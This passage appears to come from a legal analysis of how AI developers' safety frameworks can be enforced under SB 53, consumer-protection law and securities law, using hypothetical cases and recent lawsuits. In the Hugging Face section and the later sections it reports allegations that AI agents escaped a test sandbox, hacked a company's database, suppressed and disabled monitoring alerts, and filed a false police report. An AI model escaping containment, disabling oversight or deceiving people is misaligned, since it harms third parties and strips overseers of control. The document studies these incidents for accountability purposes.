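A developer has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could adopt a weaker rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new wording three weeks later. It would need dated records to prove that the amendment came before the release. Until then, its website would still display the old promise, and the state could argue that this was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

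The most prominent amendment so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes both men.

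SB 53's amendment rule probably didn't apply, because Anthropic's framework under that law is its Frontier Compliance Framework, not the policy that contained the pledge. The law's ban on misleading statements still covers what Anthropic tells the public about catastrophic risk in either document.

People who consider amendment a legitimate way out of a commitment can point out that the legislature wrote it into the law. Even Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 to Nolan as letting a company adopt a plan of its choice, "changing it as needed", so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Safety research also moves quickly, and a company that could never revise a promise would be foolish to make a detailed one. Another argument, from Karnofsky's account, is that a company that can't change a rule it can no longer bear may be tempted to distort its test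 results instead, which is worse because outsiders can't see it.

A court can't treat a properly made amendment as a breach just because the earlier promise was better. The objection is that the developer dropped its pledge just as competition made it harder to keep. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", and a pledge to pause protects nobody if it lasts only until pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. Gallagher calls this a failure that current laws cannot address. She is right about the law as it stands, which is a reason to change SB 53, for example by requiring notice before an amendment takes effect.

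### Promises too vague to break

When a promise is ambiguous, a court can choose between its possible meanings, but a vague promise has no definite boundary for a court to find. If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards and decides for itself what is appropriate, the state would have to show that the developer never made that decision or made it in bad faith.

In May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published a more loosely worded document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53. In its earlier Preparedness Framework, which remains in use, OpenAI had promised to "require" misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. In the new document, it promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and it describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory". Anthropic's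 compliance framework is similarly loose. According to Gallagher, it sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's new framework sets out risk tiers in areas including cyberattacks and loss of control, but OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. The framework's wording helps OpenAI, because it commits the company to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. The stronger claim may be that OpenAI's transparency reports left out a required summary of its risk assessments, since the statute imposes that duty and OpenAI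 can't reword it.

A company can breach specific promises even if its framework is otherwise vague. OpenAI, for example, promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If it released a model without doing so, the breach would be as clear as xAI's failure to meet its numerical target.

Mowshowitz complains that SB 53 punishes OpenAI for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A company that had promised nothing specific would have had no breach to admit. The two new frameworks are consistent with developers avoiding specific promises for this reason, but they don't prove it. Anthropic cited competition, not liability, as its reason for dropping its commitment to pause, and OpenAI also wrote its document to meet European requirements. The fines alone are a weak motive; Mowshowitz wrote that he wouldn't delay the release by even a day to avoid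 them. Developers probably worry more about being publicly accused of breaking the law, and about the chance that a specific promise will be used as evidence in a larger lawsuit.

### Cases 1 and 2

The example company's promise about the filter is as definite as xAI's, and in case 1 the company's own tests showed that the promise applied. The launch broke the promise on any reasonable reading. The executives could have avoided the breach by deleting the promise and publishing the change before the launch, but they would then have told every customer that the filter was gone.

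Case 2 depends on what "deploy" means. Most readers would say that a company has deployed a model once a few hundred businesses are using it. OpenAI uses the word even for models that never leave the company. A court would probably also look at the definition in SB 53, under which the trial probably counts as deployment. The company would have a much better defence if it had published its narrower definition before the trial, or if its earlier reports had consistently described customer trials as taking place before deployment. Without such evidence, it has probably broken its promise, even if its staff sincerely believed otherwise.

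## Safety promises as deception of the public

SB 53 binds only a few very large companies. The law against deceiving the public is much older and covers companies of every size. It applies to all public statements about a product, including voluntary ones. A regulator who uses it must show that a statement was likely to mislead people, which is different from showing that the company broke its framework. California relied on this kind of law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

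### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, defined deception in a 1983 policy statement that courts still follow. The agency must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers bought or did. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material unless the company shows otherwise.

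The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, because an honest mistake misleads a buyer as much as a lie does. If a company tells customers that its filter is running, unaware that an engineer has switched it off, it has deceived them. The FTC also doesn't need to find a customer who believed the claim.

A promise is harder to challenge as deceptive than a statement of fact, because a company can sincerely mean to keep a promise and later change its mind. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team never received that share. To show that the pledge was deceptive, a regulator would need evidence that OpenAI didn't mean it in 2023 or later implied that it was keeping the pledge. A safety framework is easier to challenge because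 it stays on the company's website. As long as a developer posts a rule that it never deploys certain models without a filter, readers will take the rule as a description of the company's current practice.

### Facebook's privacy promises

The United States had no general privacy law when websites began publishing privacy policies in the 1990s, so companies could choose what to promise. The FTC responded by treating broken privacy promises as deception. In 2002 Microsoft settled charges that it had overstated the security of Passport, its log-in service, although the FTC had not identified any break-ins.

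The case against Facebook shows how breaking such a promise can eventually cost a company billions of dollars. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking several promises to its users. For example, users could restrict their profile details to friends, but Facebook still passed the details to apps that those friends used. Facebook settled without paying a penalty. The settlement order, which became final in 2012, prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy protections and required regular outside assessments for 20 years.

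The order mattered more than a modest fine would have, because the FTC can seek a civil penalty for each violation. In 2018 the FTC opened an investigation after reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had again misled users about what it shared with their friends' apps. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and he could personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

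The FTC could pursue an AI developer as it did Facebook, but a developer that published a false safety report would most likely just receive an order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main method of getting consumers their money back. If the developer published another false report after the order, it would face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook settled both times, so no court decided whether its promises were deceptive, and a developer that fought the case in court might do better.

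European regulators can penalise a first offence. Since April 2025, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company misleads consumers if it says that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in the code, provided that the breach would affect an average consumer's decision. The EU's Code of Practice for AI might qualify as such a code. A framework that one company wrote for itself probably doesn't, though the directive's general ban on misleading statements would still cover it.

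### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff can sue on any one of these three grounds.

A violation of almost any other law counts as unfair competition under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law. A company that breached SB 53 would therefore probably violate the Unfair Competition Law too, and the state could ask for the court order that SB 53 doesn't provide.

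The "unfair" branch covers harmful conduct that no specific law forbids. In consumer cases, some California courts weigh the harm of the conduct against its usefulness, while others require a connection to a policy that the legislature has adopted. SB 53 might supply such a policy.

The "fraudulent" branch doesn't require fraud in the usual sense. The state must show only that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

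The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and only public lawyers such as the Attorney General can seek it. In setting the amount, the judge considers how willful the misconduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. The maximum is far below SB 53's $1 million, but courts may count every misleading communication as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million under this law and the state's false-advertising law. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half the maximum.

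California also recognizes a much older legal claim, public nuisance, which doesn't require a misleading statement. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a neighbourhood. A court can order the person responsible to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. In 2017 a California appeals court applied the doctrine to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Three of them later agreed to pay $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioid painkillers.

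### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that was "even more capable", according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). OpenAI meant to keep the test isolated from the internet, but agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's production database. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to the allegations summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

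OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The break-in raises questions of computer crime, but the important facts for a deception claim are how OpenAI was supervising the test and what it had told the public about that supervision.

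### What California alleges

In its November 16 complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly, tested them in environments strong enough to contain them, and conducted experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls these statements misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public.

The assurance of constant oversight looks the most vulnerable. If OpenAI gave it in roughly those words, the company will struggle to explain how hundreds of its agents attacked another business for more than two days without it noticing. It could answer that it was watching but its monitoring tools missed the attack. That answer is less convincing because OpenAI has admitted to leaving out monitoring that its own researchers thought important.

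The state also alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, that it deliberately left out the safeguards of its public models during experiments, and that it went ahead despite evidence that its defences were too weak. The state is less definite about the weeks before the attack, when it says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI could have ignored the signs only if it had noticed them, but it could have missed them through carelessness. A prosecutor who had to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly couldn't leave open which of these happened, but the state can because the fraudulent branch doesn't require knowledge.

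Some of the state's evidence could help OpenAI. The complaint describes nearly ten years of warnings by the company about AI-powered cyberattacks. These warnings help show that OpenAI understood the danger, but they also make it harder to accuse the company of hiding it. The state would answer that OpenAI warned about the risk in general while falsely reassuring the public about its own laboratory.

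California also says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to state investigators more than 80 losses of control over its agents during tests. KPBS notes that the company had publicly disclosed fewer. Bonta's office later described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). That description goes further than OpenAI's admission. As IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI reported losses of control, and nobody has confirmed that all of them were cyberattacks. An agent that ignores an instruction inside a test, for example, has escaped control without attacking anyone. Even harmless incidents could matter for a deception claim, though, because each one is a reason to doubt that the company had its experiments under strict control.

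The state also makes allegations about events before and after the attack. It says OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, the state cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents used within the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The report came too late to prove what OpenAI knew in July, but it supports the state's request for an order covering future tests.

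California wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state is also seeking the return of money acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as a violation, the maximum penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer and found a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion, though a judge would be unlikely to award anything close to that.

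The state did not sue under SB 53 itself, but it could still use the statute to support its unfair-competition claim under the unlawful branch. It would have to identify a broken promise in OpenAI's published framework, which contains few precise ones. A breach of internal policies would not be enough. The alleged assurance of constant oversight is much easier to test, wherever OpenAI made it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state disputes the last point, accusing OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues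 OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Other laboratories also struggle to contain their agents, which might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court would ask whether its testing was unreasonable. It is a weak answer to the deception claim, because if every laboratory has this problem, a company that told the public its agents were under constant oversight misled people. These are allegations, many of which the state makes on "information and belief", and nobody has proved any of them in court.

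### The other lawsuits and the FTC inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the first lawsuit by a state against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. In September the state also asked for an injunction. Florida is conducting a separate criminal inquiry.

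Florida's case is about the finished product, while California's is about what happens in the laboratory. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the state argues that OpenAI's assurances about ChatGPT's reliability are false. Part of its evidence is a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT tells users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Customers directly experience ChatGPT's tendency to agree with them, so Florida should find it easier than California to show that the point is material.

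Florida's penalties are also higher, at up to $10,000 per violation, but the state must show that the violation was willful. Under Florida's statute, a company acts willfully if it should have known that its conduct was deceptive, which most other laws would treat only as negligence. To hold Altman personally liable, the state would normally have to show that he took part in the deception, or that he knew about it and had the power to stop it, since his position as chief executive would not be enough.

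By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while seeming compassionate. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These cases involve much more visible injuries than California's, but they have less to do with safety frameworks, which mostly cover catastrophic risks.

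On November 12, four days before California filed its own suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups, describes incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits argue that the defendants know they cannot reliably control their systems and that a court must stop them.

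The nonprofits' case is almost the opposite of a deception claim. They agree with the executives' own warnings and quote them at length, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". If the companies have been as frank as the complaint suggests, the nonprofits will have to rely mainly on the unlawful and unfair branches of the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike the state, they must also show that they lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct, which the law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for advocacy groups, ruling in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. The nonprofits cannot claim civil penalties, so even a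 complete victory would produce only a court order.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation has not led the FTC to accuse any of them of deception. Settlements like the one Facebook accepted in 2012 could still change the law in practice for the whole industry, because each company under an order would risk a federal penalty for its next misleading statement about safety.

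None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on the merits by early December 2026, when the California and nonprofit suits were only weeks old.

### How a developer could defend itself

A developer might defend its safety claims as opinions, but an opinion can still mislead the public. "We believe our safeguards are sufficient" expresses a judgement, and it isn't deceptive just because experts disagree with it. But readers will assume that the developer has some basis for that judgement. If its staff had told it that the safeguards were failing, or if it had never tested them, the statement would mislead readers about the facts behind the opinion. Other claims are statements of fact, such as a claim that the example company's filter was running.

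Courts also excuse sales talk, which American lawyers call puffery, because no sensible buyer relies on vague boasting. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would qualify. In California's case, OpenAI could plausibly argue that "robust" monitoring is puffery too, since the word has no fixed meaning. The defence weakens as promises become more measurable. It is weaker for "constant" oversight, for example, because a court can check whether somebody or something was watching the whole time.

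A more serious objection is that almost nobody reads safety frameworks. People subscribe to ChatGPT for help with essays and spreadsheets, and few have ever looked at OpenAI's testing policy. A government doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement, but the FTC must still show that the claim was material to consumers. The comparison with Facebook is weaker here. Facebook's users cared about its promises because the data was theirs, whereas OpenAI's assurances about testing mainly protect strangers such as Hugging Face. A subscriber could be perfectly satisfied with a chatbot whose maker tests other models carelessly. A regulator could reply that many people prefer not to buy from a reckless company, and that business customers have particular reason to care whether a supplier can control its agents. This is probably right for businesses, but for ordinary subscribers a regulator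 would need evidence, such as surveys or marketing that used safety as a selling point.

Developers may also invoke the First Amendment, since AI safety is a matter of intense public debate. The best answer is the California Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Kasky v. Nike*. Nike had responded to accusations that it used sweatshops with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. The court held that these were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included potential customers. The Constitution doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech. The vote was 4 to 3. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then declined to decide it, and the parties settled. Under *Kasky*, OpenAI's description of how it supervises tests is probably commercial speech, but Altman's predictions about the future of humanity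 are not, and a court would violate the First Amendment by punishing him for being wrong about them.

The last likely defence is that judges lack the expertise to run an AI laboratory. California courts can decline to hear a case under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to make complex policy decisions that belong to legislators or regulators. This defence should fail against a claim of deception, because a judge can compare what a company said with what it did without deciding how anyone should test an AI model. It has more force against the orders that the plaintiffs want. A judge who required "secure" testing environments would have to define security for systems that even their makers struggle to contain, though the court could appoint an expert to help. The defence is strongest against the nonprofits, who are in effect asking one trial judge to decide how five companies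 may develop AI.

### Cases 1 to 3

In case 1, the example company's report contains an express, false statement of fact about the filter, and none of the defences fits well. The company could best argue that the filter slowed the product down, so customers were better off without it and can't have cared about the lie. But a business that buys access to a model with dangerous biological capabilities has good reason to want protection against misuse by its own staff. The FTC could obtain an order against the company, and California could sue under both the fraudulent and the unlawful branches. If 40,000 customers received the false report and a court counted each copy, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, which the state could claim in addition to a likely $2 million under SB 53. Liability doesn't depend on the executives' knowledge, but that knowledge would increase the penalty.

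The company in case 2 is worse off under deception law than under SB 53's ban on false statements, because the Unfair Competition Law has no good-faith exemption. Trial customers who had read the framework would probably have assumed that the filter was on, which is enough for the fraudulent branch. The company could argue that the legislature meant to protect such honest mistakes under other laws too. However, in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court distinguished between a law that permits conduct and a law that merely doesn't prohibit it. Only a law that permits the conduct protects a company from an unfair competition claim, and SB 53's exemption looks more like one that merely doesn't prohibit it. The company's good faith would still count in its favour when the judge set the penalty, and with only a few hundred customers the total would be modest.

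In case 3, the company announced on launch day that it was breaking its promise, so nobody who saw the announcement was deceived. The announcement would have to be as prominent as the promise, because the FTC doesn't accept a correction in small print. If the executives decided three weeks earlier to launch without the filter but left the old promise on the website, the company may still have misled anyone who signed a contract in those three weeks.

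Openness doesn't protect the company from the other branches of the Unfair Competition Law. The company broke its framework, and therefore SB 53, by launching without the filter, so California could call the launch an unlawful business practice and ask a judge to order the filter switched on. The company could tell the judge that the vaccine researchers would lose access to the model, and the judge would have some discretion over whether to grant the order and what it should contain. If the judge still ordered the filter switched on and the company kept it off, the company would be in contempt of court, however good its reasons were.

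## Safety promises as deception of investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and OpenAI has taken the first steps towards doing the same. A company that misleads the people who buy its shares may owe them damages, and executives who do it deliberately can go to prison. The same false statement could therefore cost a developer far more under securities law than under SB 53. But securities law only protects investors from deception, so a developer that tells them the truth about a reckless release has not defrauded them, even if the release endangers the public.

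### The share offerings

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. Most of the statement is a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to potential buyers. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft. It published the registration statement on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50.

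OpenAI filed its own confidential draft about a week after Anthropic, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jättarnas mörkaste vecka*. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, a Reuters report from October, says OpenAI is expected to list in 2027. As of early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a prospectus that investors could compare with its conduct.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless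 the rest of the industry does too (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

No investor appears to have sued Anthropic or OpenAI over a safety statement. The states and nonprofits suing the developers are not doing so as shareholders. Anthropic's public shareholders have owned their shares for only a few weeks, and those who bought at $83 made money on the first day.

Some investors care about AI developers' safety practices. In October Mark Levine, the New York City official who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay its initial public offering until it had dealt with its safety and governance problems. He said investors "must also assess" these issues, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. His letter would help a future plaintiff argue that safety statements matter to people who buy shares.

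### Fraud and false registration statements

The main federal ban on securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. An investor who sues under it must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement of fact;
- the fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important;
- the company intended to deceive investors or was reckless about misleading them;
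- the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling shares; and
- the investor lost money because of the deception.

Intent is usually the hardest element to prove. Since 1995 investors have had to present facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness before they can demand the company's documents. The best evidence about a safety promise is usually in test results and internal messages, so investors may need a whistleblower or a government investigation to get enough of it to proceed.

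Shareholders can prove reliance more easily, even though few of them read safety reports. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let judges presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's important public statements. Anyone who buys at that price therefore relies on those statements indirectly. Investors in OpenAI can't use this presumption while its shares remain private. Rule 10b-5 covers private sales too, but an investor in one of OpenAI's funding rounds would have to show that a safety statement influenced their decision to invest.

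The SEC can bring a case without proving that investors relied on a company's statement or lost money because of it. If the company made the statement while selling shares, some of the SEC's claims require only negligence.

A stricter rule applies to registration statements. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if its registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect, even if everyone involved believed it was true. Investors usually don't have to prove that they relied on the statement. The company can reduce the damages by showing that its share price fell for some other reason. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

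Suppose the company in case 2 writes in its registration statement that it has never deployed a dangerous model without a filter. Its staff sincerely believe a customer trial isn't deployment, so a fraud claim would probably fail. The company could still be liable under section 11, because its sincerity doesn't affect whether the statement was false.

Unlike a fraud claim, a Section 11 claim measures damages from no higher than the offering price, even if the investor paid more. This limit matters for Anthropic's shareholders. With an offering price of $83, someone who bought at $111.50 could recover at most $23 per share, not $51.50, if the shares were worth $60 at the time of the lawsuit. If the shares had fallen only to $90, that person could recover nothing.

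Investors must also show that their particular shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is usually easy in the months after an offering, because existing shareholders agree not to sell. But Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors who bought on the exchange may therefore be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering rather than from an employee.

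### General values and specific claims

Courts regularly dismiss fraud claims based on a company's general statements about its values. The leading example is *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. Cigna, a health insurer, had stressed integrity in its code of ethics and told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". In 2016 the government barred it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans because of serious violations. The share price fell, and shareholders sued.

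The court ruled that no reasonable investor would have treated such "banal and vague" statements as an assurance that Cigna was obeying the rules. Cigna had also described the rules as numerous and complicated, which the court thought suggested caution rather than confidence. The shareholders may well have shown that Cigna was badly managed, but that isn't fraud.

The SEC did better, at least initially, against SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its software and used the code to enter government networks, an attack that became public in December 2020. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security in 2023. Much of the SEC's case concerned the "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had posted on its website for customers. In it the company claimed to enforce strong passwords and to limit employees' access to what their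 jobs required. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds often ignored its password rules and gave many employees administrator rights.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the fraud claims over SolarWinds's Security Statement proceed. The company had written it for customers, but investors could read it too, and its assertions about passwords and access were specific enough to be proved false. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company praised its security in general terms, as well as those over its risk warnings.

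The ruling is useful to investors in AI companies because a safety framework is also a technical document published mainly for people other than shareholders. But it came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, and it doesn't bind other courts. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, before trial, which left the ruling in place without establishing whether SolarWinds had deceived anyone. The SEC said its decision to drop the case did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Private investors had already settled a separate lawsuit against the company for $26 million.

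### Three statements by Anthropic

The cases suggest sorting safety statements into aspirations, which express values; forecasts about what a company will do or what will happen; and factual claims, which were true or false when made. Anthropic has recently made all three kinds.

Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that "Anthropic is a deeply values-driven organization" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). This is an aspiration, and a court would almost certainly treat it like Cigna's code of ethics. Even an investor with evidence of cynical behaviour at Anthropic would struggle to say what would make the statement false.

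On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that the systems were safe. This is a forecast about Anthropic's own conduct, and it could support a fraud claim if Amodei didn't mean it or if the company had already decided to do the opposite. An investor might cite Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus as evidence that Anthropic never planned to slow down alone. But Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in releases eleven days later, which makes it hard to argue that he was insincere.

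The third statement comes from the prospectus, in which Anthropic wrote that "our models write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is a statement of fact that an investor could check against the company's records. If it had been materially false when the registration statement took effect, it could have supported a section 11 claim without proof of intent. There is no sign that it was false.

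A factual claim about protection would be a more promising target for a future plaintiff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also told investors it has strict guardrails and trusted access programmes designed to block misuse. "Strict" is vague, but whether the company has an access programme is a question of fact.

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook told investors in its 2016 annual report that improper access to users' data could damage its business, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue on that basis. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on it.

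Anthropic warned in its prospectus that someone might inadvertently disable its safeguards. That warning could be misleading if the company knew this had already happened in a serious way. Anthropic reduced this risk by describing several real incidents, including a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of its coding tool in attempted break-ins at about 30 organisations. A frank prospectus makes a deception claim harder to win, even if it reveals that the company's safety is poor.

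### Forecasts in a first public offering

In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection from investor lawsuits over forecasts. Such a lawsuit fails if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The protection covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and expressly excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual explanation is that investors can't judge a new company's forecasts by its public record, while the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

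Forecasts in Anthropic's registration statement therefore have no protection under this law, but the company isn't liable for every prediction that turns out to be wrong. Under an older doctrine created by judges, specific warnings beside a forecast can still prevent it from misleading a reasonable investor. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement doesn't create liability just because it is wrong, but it can if the company hides facts that undermine it. Consumer law treats opinions in much the same way. If Anthropic had predicted that its safeguards would keep up with its models while hiding an internal study's conclusion that they wouldn't, investors would have a serious claim.

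Section 11 doesn't cover Amodei's promise on the first day of trading, because he made it after the registration statement took effect. Anthropic might claim the protection for forecasts, but investors could reply that it doesn't apply because he spoke in connection with the offering. They have a good argument, since he was speaking about the listing itself and the banks could still buy up to 147 million more shares. Forecasts in Anthropic's later annual reports should qualify for protection.

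Since January 2026, the United Kingdom, by contrast, has protected certain forecasts even in the prospectus for a first offering, unless the company knew they were false or misleading or was reckless about whether they were.

### When deceiving investors becomes a crime

Willfully violating Rule 10b-5 is a federal crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $5 million for an individual or $25 million for a company. Willfully making a false statement of material fact in a registration statement is also a crime under the 1933 Act, with a maximum sentence of five years. For these crimes, courts generally require proof that defendants knew they were doing something wrong, but not that they knew which law they were breaking. A company can therefore be liable under section 11 for an honest mistake even though no one committed a crime.

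Prosecutors don't need to find an investor who relied on the lie or lost money. They can also charge wire fraud, which doesn't have to involve shares.

A lie to investors can be fraud even if it doesn't appear in an official filing. In 2022 a jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric-truck company Nikola, of securities and wire fraud for misleading investors about the company's technology, partly through interviews and social media. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in 2025, before he had served any of the sentence.

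### Cases 1 and 3

Suppose the example company is publicly traded. In case 1, the false claim about the filter is at least as specific as SolarWinds' claims about passwords, and the executives knew the truth. If the company repeated the claim in a registration statement, investors could also sue under section 11, and the executives who signed it could not plausibly claim to have investigated carefully.

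The company's best defence is that the lie wasn't material, because the likely SB 53 penalty is trivial for a business of its size and shareholders benefited from the extra sales. Investors would answer that those sales depended on a secret breach, and that if it were discovered, the company could face lawsuits, lose customers and be ordered to switch the filter on. They would have a strong argument if the model was an important product.

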